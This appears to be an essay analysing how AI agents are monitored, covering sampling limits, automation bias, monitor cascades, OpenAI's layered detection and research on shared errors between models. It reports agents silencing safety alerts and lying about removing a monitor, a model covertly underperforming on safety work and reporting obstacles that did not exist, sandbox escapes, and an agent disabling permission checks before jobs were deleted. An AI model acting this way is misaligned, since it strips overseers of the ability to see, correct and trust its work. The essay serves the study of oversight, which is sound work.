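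Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 search the stored transcripts. The model flagged 62 that did not come from authorised testers, and Anthropic found no worrying misuse in them. That conclusion again depends on what a model flagged. People could check it by reading a random sample of the unflagged transcripts, but even if they read 3,000 exchanges and found them all clean, there could still be up to 133,000 bad ones.

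The auditor could instead sample contractors, since Anthropic argues that serious help with a biological weapon would take repeated exchanges over weeks. There were about 50,000 contractors, so if 3,000 of them had clean records, the auditor could conclude that there were at most about 50 misusers. Checking those 3,000 would mean reading about eight million exchanges.

### Whether people judge independently

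People are likely to make different mistakes from the models they check, because human judgement does not come from a model's training run. Spiro's forecasting study offers some evidence for this, although it compared people and models on different questions. But an auditor's independence also depends on what they see before judging.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept what an automated system reports without checking it properly. Suppose an AI reviewer misses 10 per cent of harmful acts, and a person working alone misses 30 per cent. If their misses are independent, 3 per cent of harmful acts get past both. Now suppose the person sees the AI's verdict first. The warnings help, so the person misses only 5 per cent of the harmful acts the AI flagged, but the approvals are reassuring, so the person misses 80 per cent of those it passed. Now 8 per cent get past both, and the person catches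 only a fifth of the acts the AI missed.

The person's own miss rate has fallen from 30 to 12.5 per cent, so an operator who measures only reviewers' accuracy would conclude that showing them the AI's verdict had helped. The damage appears only in the joint miss rate, or in the error correlation, which has risen from 0 to 0.68.

A related problem is that code reviewers tend to accept the agent's stated intent. Carlucci and colleagues, who include researchers at the University of Oxford and SaferAI, argue that careful reviewers do this as well as hurried ones. Reviewers read the agent's explanation before the code or alongside it, so the explanation shapes what they expect to find.

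A reviewer often has little information beyond what the agent and the developer provide. In one model of a generic AI company, the decision to accept a change depends on the developer's endorsement, the agent's code and explanation, the company's review rules, and the monitor's risk score. If the score arrives too late, the decision rests mainly on the first two.

Hiding the explanation would not stop reviewers from gradually learning what looks normal from agent-written code and tests. If a company's first ten login services all use the default key, and the tests expect it, a person reviewing the eleventh has less reason to question it. The reviewer may have picked up the AI's standard this way without ever seeing an AI's verdict on that service.

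Carlucci and colleagues did not measure either effect. They also used a language model to suggest candidate patterns, which they then reviewed themselves, and they acknowledge that its suggestions may have influenced which patterns they considered. A company would need its own records to find out how much independence its reviewers have lost.

### What people catch and what AI reviewers catch

People and AI reviewers find different problems. Sheahan had AI judges examine ChatGPT conversations and explain what had gone wrong, and the judges noticed some failures that users apparently hadn't. But in one conversation, ChatGPT responded to an ambiguous request with a spreadsheet macro that deleted entire rows, and the mistake became clear only when the user ran the macro and complained about the lost data. A reviewer with only the request and the code might have approved the macro.

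Comparisons like these require a standard for what counts as a failure, usually human judgement. Sheahan also tested the AI judges against labels from human experts, and newer models agreed with the experts more closely. This is good evidence that the judges were getting better at finding failures that experts can see. But if a judge notices a real failure that the experts overlooked, it counts as a false alarm in this test.

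People's advantage is greatest when they can observe the result directly. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) describes one operator whose software was written by AI agents. Trying out changes on a test copy worked well for behaviour the operator could see. The clearest failures were in backups, audits, monitoring and automatic recovery, where the operator depended on software-generated reports. Extra AI reviewers helped, but the operator could not treat their conclusions as fact. This is a single case, but the same problem applies more generally. A person who reads a report that a backup succeeded has no better evidence than an AI that reads the same report, unless the person also checks the result directly, for example by restoring the backup.

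According to ai.rud.is, an Anthropic employee whose AI use the company did not log gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster. The agent started other agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. People noticed the missing jobs without any monitor. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this. Visible damage is a signal independent of any monitor, but it comes too late to prevent the harm, and an agent that quietly copies data may leave no visible sign.

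In other cases, automatic monitors catch what an audit misses. Anthropic tested its pre-release audit on a model it had deliberately trained to insert bugs only once it had worked through several sessions with the same memory file. The audit, which combines human and automated work, missed the problem, but Anthropic's monitoring detected the harmful behaviour when it occurred. Neither human nor automated auditors can find a behaviour that never occurs in the cases they examine.

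### Designs that protect an auditor's independence

The simplest protection is to make auditors record a judgement before they see the AI's verdict or the agent's explanation. They can then read both and revise their judgement. If the operator keeps the original and revised judgements, it can measure how often auditors correct a mistake after seeing the AI's verdict and how often they drop a correct objection. Audits take longer this way, because auditors have to work out for themselves what the code is for.

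Auditors should also read raw records for at least some cases. Summaries save time, but a model that does not recognise an act as harmful may leave it out, and an auditor who reads only the summary will miss it. For the login service, the auditor could read the code and its settings, or try to forge a session token.

An operator can measure how well auditors recognise faults by planting known faults among their cases without telling them which ones. Airport security software similarly adds images of fake weapons to X-ray scans of real bags. If an auditor finds 14 of 20 planted faults, the estimated recognition rate is 70 per cent. If the same auditor finds seven real faults, the sample probably contained about ten. With only 20 planted faults, though, the true rate could be anywhere from about 46 to 88 per cent.

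The estimate also assumes that the planted faults are as hard to recognise as the real ones. If a language model writes the planted faults, it may leave out the kinds that language models overlook, which would make the auditor seem better at finding faults than they are. An operator could instead use faults from past incidents or from human attackers, and include some that the AI monitors are known to miss.

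Anthropic has published a small test in which it inserted five transcripts of attacks, made by people in an internal exercise, into a day's traffic. The second stage of its monitoring system forwarded four of them. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 28 to 99 per cent. The test measured whether attacks reach researchers, not whether researchers recognise them. Anthropic also acknowledges that it has not evaluated how well its follow-up investigations catch misaligned models.

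Finally, an operator can have some experts regularly review cases without any AI help. Someone who spends years confirming an AI's findings gets little practice at finding problems alone, and may be unable to do so when the AI fails. The operator also needs these unaided reviews as a baseline to tell whether its auditors still notice anything that the AI does not.

### How much people can read

Anthropic says in its April update that its researchers review about 50 cases a week, and elsewhere in the update that one part of the system sends them around 30 summaries a week. Reading the 30,000 cases needed to find a 1-in-10,000 behaviour would take more than eleven years at 50 a week, and about nineteen at 30 a week. OpenAI's human reviewers appear to have a similar workload. Carlucci and colleagues cite OpenAI's report of about 1,000 moderately serious cases over five months, or roughly 46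 a week.

More staff would help, but the work is demanding. At half an hour per case, 30,000 cases would take 15,000 hours, or more than eight years of full-time work for one person. Srikumar and Nguyen point out that security analysts already face thousands of alerts a day, many of them false, and that 71 per cent of staff in security operations centres experience burnout. Reviewing an AI agent can also require specialist knowledge. For instance, a reviewer judging whether an agent was right to reject a bank customer has to know enough about banking to tell a defensible decision from a discriminatory one.

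People may also review an action too late to stop it. Diario TI reports that a Claude model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police on 18 July 2026, and that Anthropic discovered it on 28 September. Outside the training of OpenAI's most advanced models, the company's monitoring system alerts people only during working hours. These alerts are switched off for internal coding-agent traffic.

With so little capacity, an operator has to decide how much of it to use on unflagged cases. A team that reads 50 cases a week could draw ten of them at random from unflagged traffic, or 520 a year. If the team recognised every harmful act and found none in a year, it could be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about 1 in 170 unflagged cases were harmful. That bound is far too weak to rule out a rare catastrophe, but the random sample could expose a common blind spot that the other 40 cases a week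 would never reveal.

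## Arranging different checks in one system

Anthropic's researchers review about 50 cases a week, so automatic monitors have to select those cases. How an operator connects the monitors determines whether their differences reduce misses or false alarms.

### One flag or all three

Suppose an operator has three monitors whose errors are independent. Each catches 90 per cent of harmful acts and raises a false alarm on 1 per cent of acceptable ones. In an any-flag arrangement, every monitor examines every act, and a single flag raises the alarm. A harmful act gets through only if all three monitors miss it. The probability of that is 0.1³, or 0.1 per cent, so the arrangement catches 99.9 per cent of harmful acts. But an acceptable act avoids a false alarm only if all three monitors pass it, so the false alarm rate is 1 − 0.99³, or about 3 per cent.

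In a cascade, each monitor examines only what the previous one flagged, and the alarm sounds only if the last monitor also flags the act. The cascade catches a harmful act only if all three monitors flag it, so it catches 0.9³, or about 73 per cent, of harmful acts. It raises a false alarm on about one acceptable act in a million, because all three monitors would have to flag the same act wrongly.

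If agents perform a million acts and 100 of them are harmful, the any-flag arrangement catches nearly all 100 but also raises about 29,700 false alarms. At 50 cases a week, people would need more than eleven years to read them. The cascade catches 73 of the harmful acts and raises about one false alarm, so people could read everything it flags within two weeks.

Correlated misses harm the any-flag arrangement and help the cascade. An act escapes the any-flag arrangement only if every monitor misses it, which correlation makes more likely. An act escapes the cascade if even one monitor misses it, so fewer acts escape when the monitors all miss the same ones. Suppose each of three monitors misses 100 of 1,000 harmful acts. The cascade catches 900 if they all miss the same 100, but only 700 if no two monitors miss the same act.

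The table compares the two arrangements and a majority vote. Its middle column uses the earlier example in which a tenth of harmful acts are hard for every monitor to catch, which gives an error correlation of 0.64:

| Flags needed for an alarm | Caught if misses are independent | Caught if r = 0.64 | Caught if misses are identical | False alarms if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any one | 99.9% | 94.5% | 90% | 3% |
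| Any two | 97.2% | 90.7% | 90% | 0.03% |
| All three (cascade) | 72.9% | 84.8% | 90% | 0.0001% |

Correlated false alarms have the opposite effect. If all three monitors raise false alarms on the same acceptable acts, the any-flag system's false alarm rate falls from 3 to 1 per cent, while the cascade's rises from 0.0001 to 1 per cent. A cascade of three identical monitors would catch more misconduct than a cascade of three independent ones, but the second and third monitors would remove no false alarms, so there would be no reason to run them.

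The stages of a cascade don't have to be equally strict. Suppose the first monitor flags 99 per cent of harmful acts and 10 per cent of acceptable ones, and two more careful monitors each catch 95 per cent of harmful acts and flag 1 per cent of acceptable ones. If all three monitors' errors are independent, the cascade catches 89 per cent of harmful acts and raises about ten false alarms per million acceptable acts. The careful monitors examine about a tenth of the traffic. The cascade can't catch more than the 99 per cent of harmful acts that the first monitor passes on, however good the later monitors are.

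An operator can also combine the two arrangements. Two of the original three monitors could examine every act, and the third would examine any act that either of them flags. This catches 89 per cent of harmful acts and raises about 200 false alarms per million. The first two monitors should be as different as possible, because nothing later in the system can catch a harmful act that both miss.

### OpenAI's four layers

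OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (29 October 2026) describes a cascade of four layers, numbered 0 to 3. The cascade is meant to detect behaviour the company does not intend, such as deception, unauthorised actions and attempts to manipulate an evaluation.

The checks that need the least computing power run first because monitoring uses a lot of it. According to Xataka's *Qué significa que las empresas de IA estén teniendo problemas de alineación*, OpenAI estimated in August that monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing power needed to run the monitored models, although the figure varies widely with the kind of work.

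| Layer | What it reads | What happens if it misses a harmful act |
|---|---|---|
| 0: activation probes | The agent's activations | The review ends, except for a random 5% of unflagged traffic |
| 1: model reviewer | Recent conversation, chain of thought and tool use | The review of that stretch of work ends |
| 2: investigating agent | The agent's full history and the results of running code | Nobody receives an alert |
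| 3: automated investigation | Network logs, system telemetry and past incidents | Nobody receives an alert |

Telemetry is data that computers automatically record about their own operation. Layer 3 covers only sensitive workloads, such as evaluations, training and internal use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. For other work, the Layer 2 investigator can alert people directly.

OpenAI has set the probes to catch as many cases as possible, even if this causes more false alarms. But it is still evaluating whether the probes can detect unfamiliar kinds of misconduct, according to Diario TI. It therefore sends the model reviewer a random 5 per cent of the traffic that the probes did not flag.

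The random sample is mainly useful for revealing what the probes miss. If they miss 1,000 harmful acts of some new kind, about 50 will reach the reviewer, which is enough to expose the problem if the reviewer recognises most of them. The sample adds little to the total number of harmful acts caught. If the probes flag 95 per cent of them, the sample raises the share that reaches the reviewer only to 95.25 per cent. If the probes flag a tenth of all traffic, the sample also increases the reviewer's workload by almost half, from 10 to 14.5 per cent of the traffic.

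The sample won't reveal a blind spot that the reviewer shares with the probes. The reviewer could examine all 50 of those acts and pass them, as the probes did. To find the blind spot, OpenAI would need people, or a monitor with different weaknesses, to examine part of the sample.

Internal Codex traffic and the training of frontier models by reinforcement learning skip the probes and go straight to the reviewer. NDTV Profit attributes this to "the sensitivity of the probes". That could mean the probes flag too much of this traffic to be a useful filter, or that OpenAI does not trust them to catch enough of it. Either way, the reviewer still checks anything in these workloads that the probes would have missed. In the earlier cascade of three equal monitors, removing one raises the share of harmful acts caught from 73 to 81 per cent, but also raises false alarms from one in a million to one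 in 10,000.

But skipping the probes removes the only layer that does not rely on the agent's text or actions. OpenAI could instead run the probes alongside the reviewer and let either one send a case to the investigator. The reviewer would still read everything, and the probes could flag cases that look harmless in the text. The investigator would then have to handle more false alarms.

### What the later layers add

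The model reviewer sees the same context the agent had when it acted. For Codex and frontier training, it checks the agent's work at the end of each turn and whenever the agent condenses its earlier work to make room for more. OpenAI is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes. If the reviewer misses misconduct in one turn, it may still catch the agent in a later one.

When the reviewer flags something, an investigating agent reconstructs what happened. One type of investigator looks for security incidents that may need immediate action, such as an agent escaping its sandbox. Another looks for behaviour that researchers should study even if it poses no immediate danger.

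The layers differ much more in the evidence they use and how deeply they investigate than in model family. The probes use the monitored model's own activations, and the only models that Diario TI names as the basis for OpenAI's monitors are OpenAI's own. monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026) observe in *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* that developers often build AI monitors from their own internal models. OpenAI's monitors based on GPT-5.6 Sol detected significantly more cases than those based on two other GPT-5.6 models, although part of the advantage came from instructions that OpenAI had optimised for Sol.

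The default key in the login example could get through such a system, because a deception probe and a reviewer that learned from similar templates may both pass it. The investigating agent could find the problem by running the service, but it would never receive the case.

In OpenAI's internal use, some critical alerts automatically pause the work. When immediate alerts are on, high-priority ones usually reach OpenAI's security and training teams within 15 minutes. OpenAI limits these alerts outside frontier training because too many are still false. It is working on a safeguard that would pause an agent's work if nobody dismissed a critical alert within 30 minutes.

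OpenAI has adapted the system for some outside use of its most capable models. In this version, the system can pause a conversation and give the user information to review, and business customers can have alerts sent to their own security teams. Flagged cases do not routinely go to OpenAI's human reviewers. This arrangement helps when an agent exceeds a customer's instructions, but not when the customer wants the harmful act.

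When a monitor flags a model's work during training, OpenAI leaves the model's reward unchanged and keeps the flagged example in the training data, so that the model does not learn to hide misconduct from several layers of oversight at once. According to Diario TI's *Cómo vigilan OpenAI, Anthropic y Google DeepMind a sus propios agentes* (2026), Anthropic also avoids training its models against a monitor that looks for cheating in its training data.

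### A replay and a live detection

In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a closed environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They ran code on dozens of its servers and obtained credentials. OpenAI hadn't switched on its misalignment monitors for those evaluations, so the monitors' design made no difference.

OpenAI later replayed the recorded behaviour through its expanded system. In the replay, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. OpenAI believes this would have given people enough time to intervene. Diario TI notes that nobody has published an independent validation of OpenAI's reconstruction.

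OpenAI expanded the system because of this incident, so the replay shows that the new monitors can detect a failure the company already knew about. It is weaker evidence that they can detect unfamiliar failures. The recorded agents also could not react to the monitoring, whereas live agents might.

Even a 30-hour warning could be too short if nobody reads it promptly. The July agents were in an evaluation, and in October OpenAI still alerted people about evaluations only during working hours. An alert sent on a Friday evening could go unread for more than 60 hours, until Monday morning. In that case, the warning would help only if it also paused the work automatically, as some critical alerts do.

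A case from September is better evidence because the monitors were running live. During a training run, a model used a misconfigured network setting to reach the internet from an environment that was supposed to be isolated. Business Today reports that the monitoring system flagged the breach within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. OpenAI then paused frontier reinforcement learning while it strengthened its containment. If this run already skipped the probes, as frontier training now does, they did not help detect the breach.

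One success doesn't show how many escapes the system misses. Diario TI reports that OpenAI's October account gives no detection rates. Without those rates, outsiders cannot calculate how much the four layers catch together.

Gaps in coverage can limit how many harmful acts a system catches more than the accuracy of any layer does. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, tested the version of OpenAI's monitoring in use until 21 July. They found that about 10 per cent of the Codex traffic that should have been monitored between May and July might have gone unreviewed. If a tenth of harmful acts never reach a monitor, even four perfect layers will catch only 90 per cent. The test was a pilot, OpenAI could redact confidential information, and the testers did not assess the later changes. OpenAI says it has fixed most of the weaknesses they found.

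### Monitors that read the same evidence

Monitors that read the same document all depend on it being accurate and complete. Suppose an agent's transcript fails to show the harm in 5 per cent of harmful acts, and three monitors each independently miss 10 per cent of the harmful acts that the transcript does show. If any one of them can raise the alarm, together they miss 5% + 95% × 0.1%, or about 5.1 per cent. Adding more monitors that read the same transcript cannot bring this below 5 per cent.

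Now suppose each monitor reads a separate record, each with an independent 5 per cent gap. Each monitor then misses 14.5 per cent of harmful acts, but all three miss the same act in only 0.3 per cent of cases. The monitors are no better than before, but a gap in one record no longer affects all three.

Accountants have long used the same principle by comparing an invoice with the purchase order and the record of delivery before paying it. Three accountants who each read only the invoice would provide much less protection, even if they had trained at different firms.

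If an operator requires approval from three of five monitors for an act, all three approvals may come from monitors that read the same transcript. *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* (Zanolini, 2026) studies payment approvals and recommends counting the independent sources behind the approvals instead of the votes.

Two records with different names may have the same source. A dashboard and a daily summary don't provide independent evidence if a program generates both from one log. A log that the agent writes also adds little evidence beyond the agent's transcript.

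OpenAI's system uses independent evidence, but only in Layer 3, after the reviewer and the investigator have found a case suspicious. A network log can then confirm the suspicion or clear the agent, which mainly reduces false alarms. The log cannot help catch an act that looked harmless in the transcript, because that act never reaches Layer 3. A simple rule that flags every outside connection from an isolated environment could run alongside the probes and catch some of those acts. OpenAI may already have such alarms among its ordinary security tools.

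Sometimes neither the transcript nor the chain of thought shows what is wrong. thezvi's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* describes a case, disclosed by OpenAI, in which researchers noticed Astra adding unnecessary steps to safety research, abandoning solutions that worked, and reporting obstacles that did not exist or that it had caused itself. In most of these sessions, the chain of thought showed no obvious decision to underperform, and the monitors did not flag the behaviour as misalignment.

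OpenAI then gave Astra matched coding tasks, some framed as safety research and others as work on improving AI capabilities. Astra completed about 10 per cent of the hidden requirements in the safety tasks and about 16 per cent in the capabilities tasks. A monitor reading one session could easily mistake the underperformance for ordinary poor work. The difference became clear only when researchers compared results across many tasks. Marcus Williams, quoted by thezvi, says there is no evidence that the underperformance was strategic. He thinks a simpler explanation is that the model found the tasks questionable but did not want to refuse openly.

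OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* acknowledges that monitors may miss misbehaviour and argues that several kinds of evidence together are stronger than any one. The company combines fixed tests, observations of real use, and AI auditors that change tasks and environments to provoke misconduct. When an auditor provokes misconduct, OpenAI can also check whether its safeguards would have detected and contained it.

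### When one change disables every monitor

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that the company's layers of protection reduce its dependence on any single safeguard. This is true only if the layers do not all rely on one other thing that can fail. In the any-flag arrangement, a change that disables all three independent monitors during 1 per cent of harmful acts raises the joint miss rate from 0.1 to 1.1 per cent. Adding a fourth monitor to the same system, where the same change would disable it too, would lower that rate by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

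In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed two cases in which agents doing ordinary engineering work weakened their own monitoring. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) dates the cases to 3 and 6 October. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026) describes how each happened.

On 3 October, an agent running on GPT-6.1 Sol was building evaluation tasks from employees' feedback in Slack, a workplace chat app. A researcher had told it not to post anything there. The agent eventually decided that this instruction also covered automatic safety alerts and had them suppressed. The monitor kept recording its findings, but no person received them. The agent told the researcher only that it had sent no messages.

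A second agent, working under the first, had initially agreed that the alerts should stay on and warned against silencing them. When the first agent reversed its decision and ordered the alerts silenced, the second complied. It had recognised the problem but had no independent authority to stop it or report it to a person.

On 6 October, an agent running on GPT-6 Astra removed the monitor while copying part of one program into another. It also removed a test that was supposed to guarantee monitoring. When the user asked whether it had removed the monitor, the agent said it had not.

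OpenAI gave neither case its highest severity rating, and no safeguard automatically stopped either run. Engadget's *OpenAI's agents disabled their own safety monitoring systems* reports that both occurred during internal coding tasks and that neither led to a break-in at an outside company. OpenAI had also seen several cases in which a monitored agent launched new software without monitoring. In March, David Rein of METR found a similar gap at Anthropic, where an error had left its agents' calls to subagents unreviewed. Anthropic fixed the error within 24 hours.

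OpenAI says it does not yet have a satisfying explanation for the October cases. The models may not understand why monitoring matters, or they may have a tendency to evade it. The company plans to investigate by running paired evaluations, rerunning the agents from the same point, and examining their activations. Whether an agent switches off the alerts on purpose or because it misunderstood an instruction, the immediate effect is that people don't receive them.

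A monitor from another developer would not have helped if it had reported through the same suppressed alerts, or if the agent had removed it in the same change. The alerts and monitoring settings also need separate administration.

OpenAI already required a reviewer called Auto-Review for all internal Codex use, and it was supposed to block attempts to get around security measures. OpenAI has now given it specific instructions to detect and block attempts to disable the monitoring. This should help with attempts the reviewer recognises, but the protection still depends on the reviewer noticing them.

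OpenAI also plans to require a safety case, a structured argument that the monitoring is adequate, for every type of workload. It plans to automatically stop any workload that doesn't meet this requirement. This could provide stronger protection, because a simple rule can check whether a monitor is connected without judging why an agent removed it. In the October cases, work continued by default without monitoring or alerts. Automatic termination would stop such work instead.

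The operator could regularly send a harmless test case through the whole system and stop the work if the alert fails to reach the people responsible. Checking only that the monitor is running would have missed the failure on 3 October, when the monitor was running but its alerts had stopped. Agents must not be able to change the program that performs the test. The test would also stop legitimate work whenever the monitoring broke down, which would give staff a reason to ask for exemptions. Each exemption would allow another workload to run without monitoring.

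## Whether frontier AI is varied enough

A network log or a rule program can catch some misconduct without any understanding of the work. Much of what an agent does is too complicated for that, and an operator who wants a second opinion on it needs another capable AI model. A pessimistic argument holds that no such model will be different enough:

1. A few developers train similar designs on overlapping data, refine them in similar ways, and train partly on one another's outputs.
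2. These similarities lead the models to make the same errors.
3. The share of errors that models have in common grows as they become more capable.
4. The only monitors able to follow a frontier system's work are therefore the ones most likely to miss what it gets wrong.

If capable models do share their errors, the operator's remedy depends on the cause. For example, a monitor trained on different data helps only if shared training data causes the errors.

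### What developers' models have in common

Developers use similar methods. Dung and Mai (2025) note in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* that all state-of-the-art general-purpose systems follow the same deep-learning approach. Developers typically train a model to predict text, fine-tune it on example answers, and then adjust it with reinforcement learning based on ratings. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) suggest in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that researchers take similar approaches because many of them want AI that reasons like a person, and because designs that suit existing computer chips are more likely to succeed.

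Overlap in training data is harder to establish, because developers of proprietary models rarely disclose what they use. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) found in *Artificial Hivemind* that answers from DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, closely resembled those from OpenAI's GPT-4o. They suggest that developers may share data pipelines, or that text written by AI may have contaminated the training data, but did not test either explanation. It would be circular to infer the overlap from the similar answers and then use it to explain them.

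There is better evidence that one model can pick up errors from another's output. Goel and colleagues trained larger models on a smaller model's answers to a set of questions. The small model got some of these questions wrong that the large model could answer after training on the correct labels. When trained on the small model's answers instead, the large model got 71.9 per cent of them right. Because each question had only two options, it gave the small model's wrong answer to the other 28.1 per cent.

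Not all of those errors came from the small model, because a second training run changes some answers anyway. The training method also encouraged the large model to rely on its own predictions, which probably reduced copying. The experiment used models with at most 9 billion parameters and labels for one task at a time, so the 28 per cent does not apply to a frontier model trained on a large mix of text, only some of it written by AI. The experiment does show that a stronger model can pick up some of a weaker model's errors without picking up most of them.

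### Similar answers to open-ended questions

Jiang and colleagues produced the best-known evidence that different developers' models give similar answers. They collected 100 requests with no single right answer, such as a request for a metaphor about time, and had 25 models answer each one 50 times. They turned every answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content, and calculated how similar the embeddings were. A similarity of 1 means two embeddings point in the same direction.

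Answers from different models had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair of models, compared with 0.1 to 0.2 for answers to unrelated requests. Some models used the same wording. For example, when asked to describe a range of phone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our". Jiang and colleagues warn that a group of models may not provide real diversity if its members share training and alignment methods.

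The comparison with unrelated requests makes the effect look larger than it is, because any two answers to the same request share a topic and much of their vocabulary. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) point this out in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* and instead measured pairs of answers that responded to the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20 to 32 per cent of them scored above 0.8, the level that Jiang and colleagues had treated as a sign of convergence. In Jiang and colleagues' study, pairs of answers to the same request exceeded 0.8 about two to three times as often as these pairs did, so some convergence remains after the correction.

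The models converge in their metaphors about time. Jiang and colleagues saw two main groups of answers, one about rivers and a smaller one about weavers. Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model label the comparison in each of 2,150 answers from 43 of the original models. Rivers appeared in 90.2 per cent of the answers and weaving in 3.3 per cent, and there were many other rare comparisons. In their own sample from 15 newer models, 80.5 per cent of the answers used a river.

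A person might choose a river too, since the comparison goes back at least to the Greek philosopher Heraclitus. Neither team has a human baseline. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect one from paid online participants, but gave up because they suspected that AI had written most of the answers.

The models also remain partly distinguishable. Jiang and colleagues took the 50 most similar answers to each request and found that they came from about eight models on average. The average would have been one if each set of similar answers had come from a single model, and about 22 if similarity had not depended on which model wrote the answer.

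For an operator choosing monitors, the main weakness of this research is that it measures whether models produce similar content, such as the same popular metaphor, rather than whether they make the same errors. Tieman and Markou used the same 100 requests and found that similarity in content had almost no relation to how often two models failed together on benchmarks. Two models that both write about rivers can still notice different faults in a login service.

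A less famous part of *Artificial Hivemind* is more relevant to monitoring because it tests language models as judges. Jiang and colleagues compared the models' scores with 31,250 human ratings and preferences, collected from 25 people per item. The scores matched people's average judgement less well when the answers were of similar quality or when people disagreed. If close cases are hard for every model, several monitors will tend to miss the same ones. But part of the drop is statistical. Random error affects the ranking more when answers are closer in quality, so the match would get worse even if the models judged equally well.

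### Convergence inside the models

The broader claim that AI models are becoming alike goes back to a 2024 paper by Huh and colleagues. Their Platonic Representation Hypothesis holds that neural networks trained on different data for different purposes converge on a shared statistical model of reality. The claim is about the models' representations, the numbers they use to encode each text or image.

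To compare two models, Huh and colleagues gave both the same items and found each item's k nearest neighbours in each model, the items that the model encodes most similarly. They then calculated:

alignment = average number of neighbours the two models have in common / k

With k = 10, for example, a score of 0.3 would mean that, on average, three of an item's ten neighbours were the same in both models.

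Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models with varied designs and training data, and found that the most capable ones had the most similar representations. Using pictures and their captions, they also found that better language models aligned more closely with vision models. But this alignment reached only 0.16 out of a possible 1, and they leave open whether that is a lot.

"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" gives three reasons to expect models to represent the world more similarly as they get larger. A model that must do many tasks has fewer workable ways to represent the world than a model that does one. A larger model is more likely to find the best of these. Training also favours simple solutions, which narrows the choice further.

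Part of the measured convergence came from the method. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) show that larger models can score as more similar even when their representations are unrelated. Larger models use more numbers to represent each item, which raises some similarity scores by chance. Researchers also often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. There are 576 such comparisons for two models with 24 layers each and 9,216 for two with 96 layers, so the best match is higher by chance alone.

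To remove this effect, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the items so that they no longer corresponded across the two models, recorded how high the scores still went, and counted only similarity above that level. Most of the convergence in measures of overall structure disappeared. The models still matched in which items were neighbours, but not in the distances between them. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming, but similarly says that the link between a model's performance and its similarity to others appears only when researchers count shared neighbours.

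Other critics question how to interpret the remaining evidence. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) points out that the measures that kept their trend differ from those that lost it in what they compare, as well as in scale. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects to inferring a single underlying reality from similar representations, because models might share only a statistical picture of their data, and some of the similarity may be spurious.

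Agreement about neighbours could matter for monitoring even without agreement about distances. A monitor judges an unfamiliar act partly by the familiar acts it resembles. If two models both encode a default key as similar to thousands of harmless lines of template code, both may approve it. Applying the findings this way is a guess, since Huh and colleagues and Gröger and colleagues compared representations and did not count shared mistakes.

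### When agreement is harmless

Benchmark studies by Kim and colleagues and by Goel and colleagues provide the direct evidence that more capable models share more of their errors. In Goel and colleagues' data, the trend held within each subject. It was stronger among models further trained to follow instructions, which suggests that similar later training contributes to it. Models were only slightly more similar on harder questions, so difficulty explains little of the trend.

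Critics can object that some of the "errors" are mistakes in the benchmark. If the answer key is wrong, two good models will both give the right answer and the benchmark will record a shared error. The same thing happens when a question is ambiguous and good models all prefer a reading that the question's author did not intend.

This can make shared errors appear to grow with capability even if they do not. Suppose that 5 per cent of a benchmark's answer keys are wrong, each question has four options, and two equally good models make real mistakes independently of each other. Their similarity on Goel and colleagues' measure, CAPA, would then be:

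| Each model's real error rate | Measured CAPA |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.02 |
| 30% | 0.07 |
| 10% | 0.28 |
| 5% | 0.47 |

As models improve, a larger share of their recorded errors comes from wrong answer keys, and every model shares those errors. Goel and colleagues chose benchmarks on which leading models still made many mistakes, so a few wrong keys probably had little effect on their result. The problem would be much worse for current models on an old benchmark. Tieman and Markou's correction for tempting wrong answers does not fully solve it, because their formula for chance still assumes that two models' errors are independent. The safest remedy is for people to read the cases that every model got wrong and check the key. An operator testing monitors should also check whether the acts that every monitor missed were really harmful.

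Another objection is that convergence does no harm if models converge on the truth. Huh and colleagues expect larger models to state fewer falsehoods if their training data are varied and informative enough. The share of harmful acts that two monitors both miss can fall even as their errors become more correlated. If each monitor misses 20 per cent of harmful acts and their errors have a correlation of 0.3, both miss 8.8 per cent. If each improves to missing only 5 per cent, both miss about 4 per cent, even if the correlation has risen to 0.8.

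The operator is safer because each monitor is better, but the second monitor now catches only 19 per cent of the first monitor's misses, down from 56 per cent. The comparison assumes that the agent's misconduct has not become harder to detect, although the same advances would probably improve the agent too.

A model can also learn its data accurately and still make a harmful mistake. Huh and colleagues say a larger model's biases should match those in its data more closely, but they don't say the biases should disappear. Default keys are common in template code, for example, and a model that has correctly learned this may still approve one. And a model can't learn from general facts about the world whether a particular company has authorised its agent to delete a log.

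### Monitors built to be different

The pessimistic argument applies mainly to general-purpose monitors. Huh and colleagues limit their claim to systems that do well at many tasks, and acknowledge that a specialised system's representations may have little in common with those of other systems. A monitor that examines only network traffic does not need to resemble a coding agent. The argument does not apply to proof checkers or human auditors.

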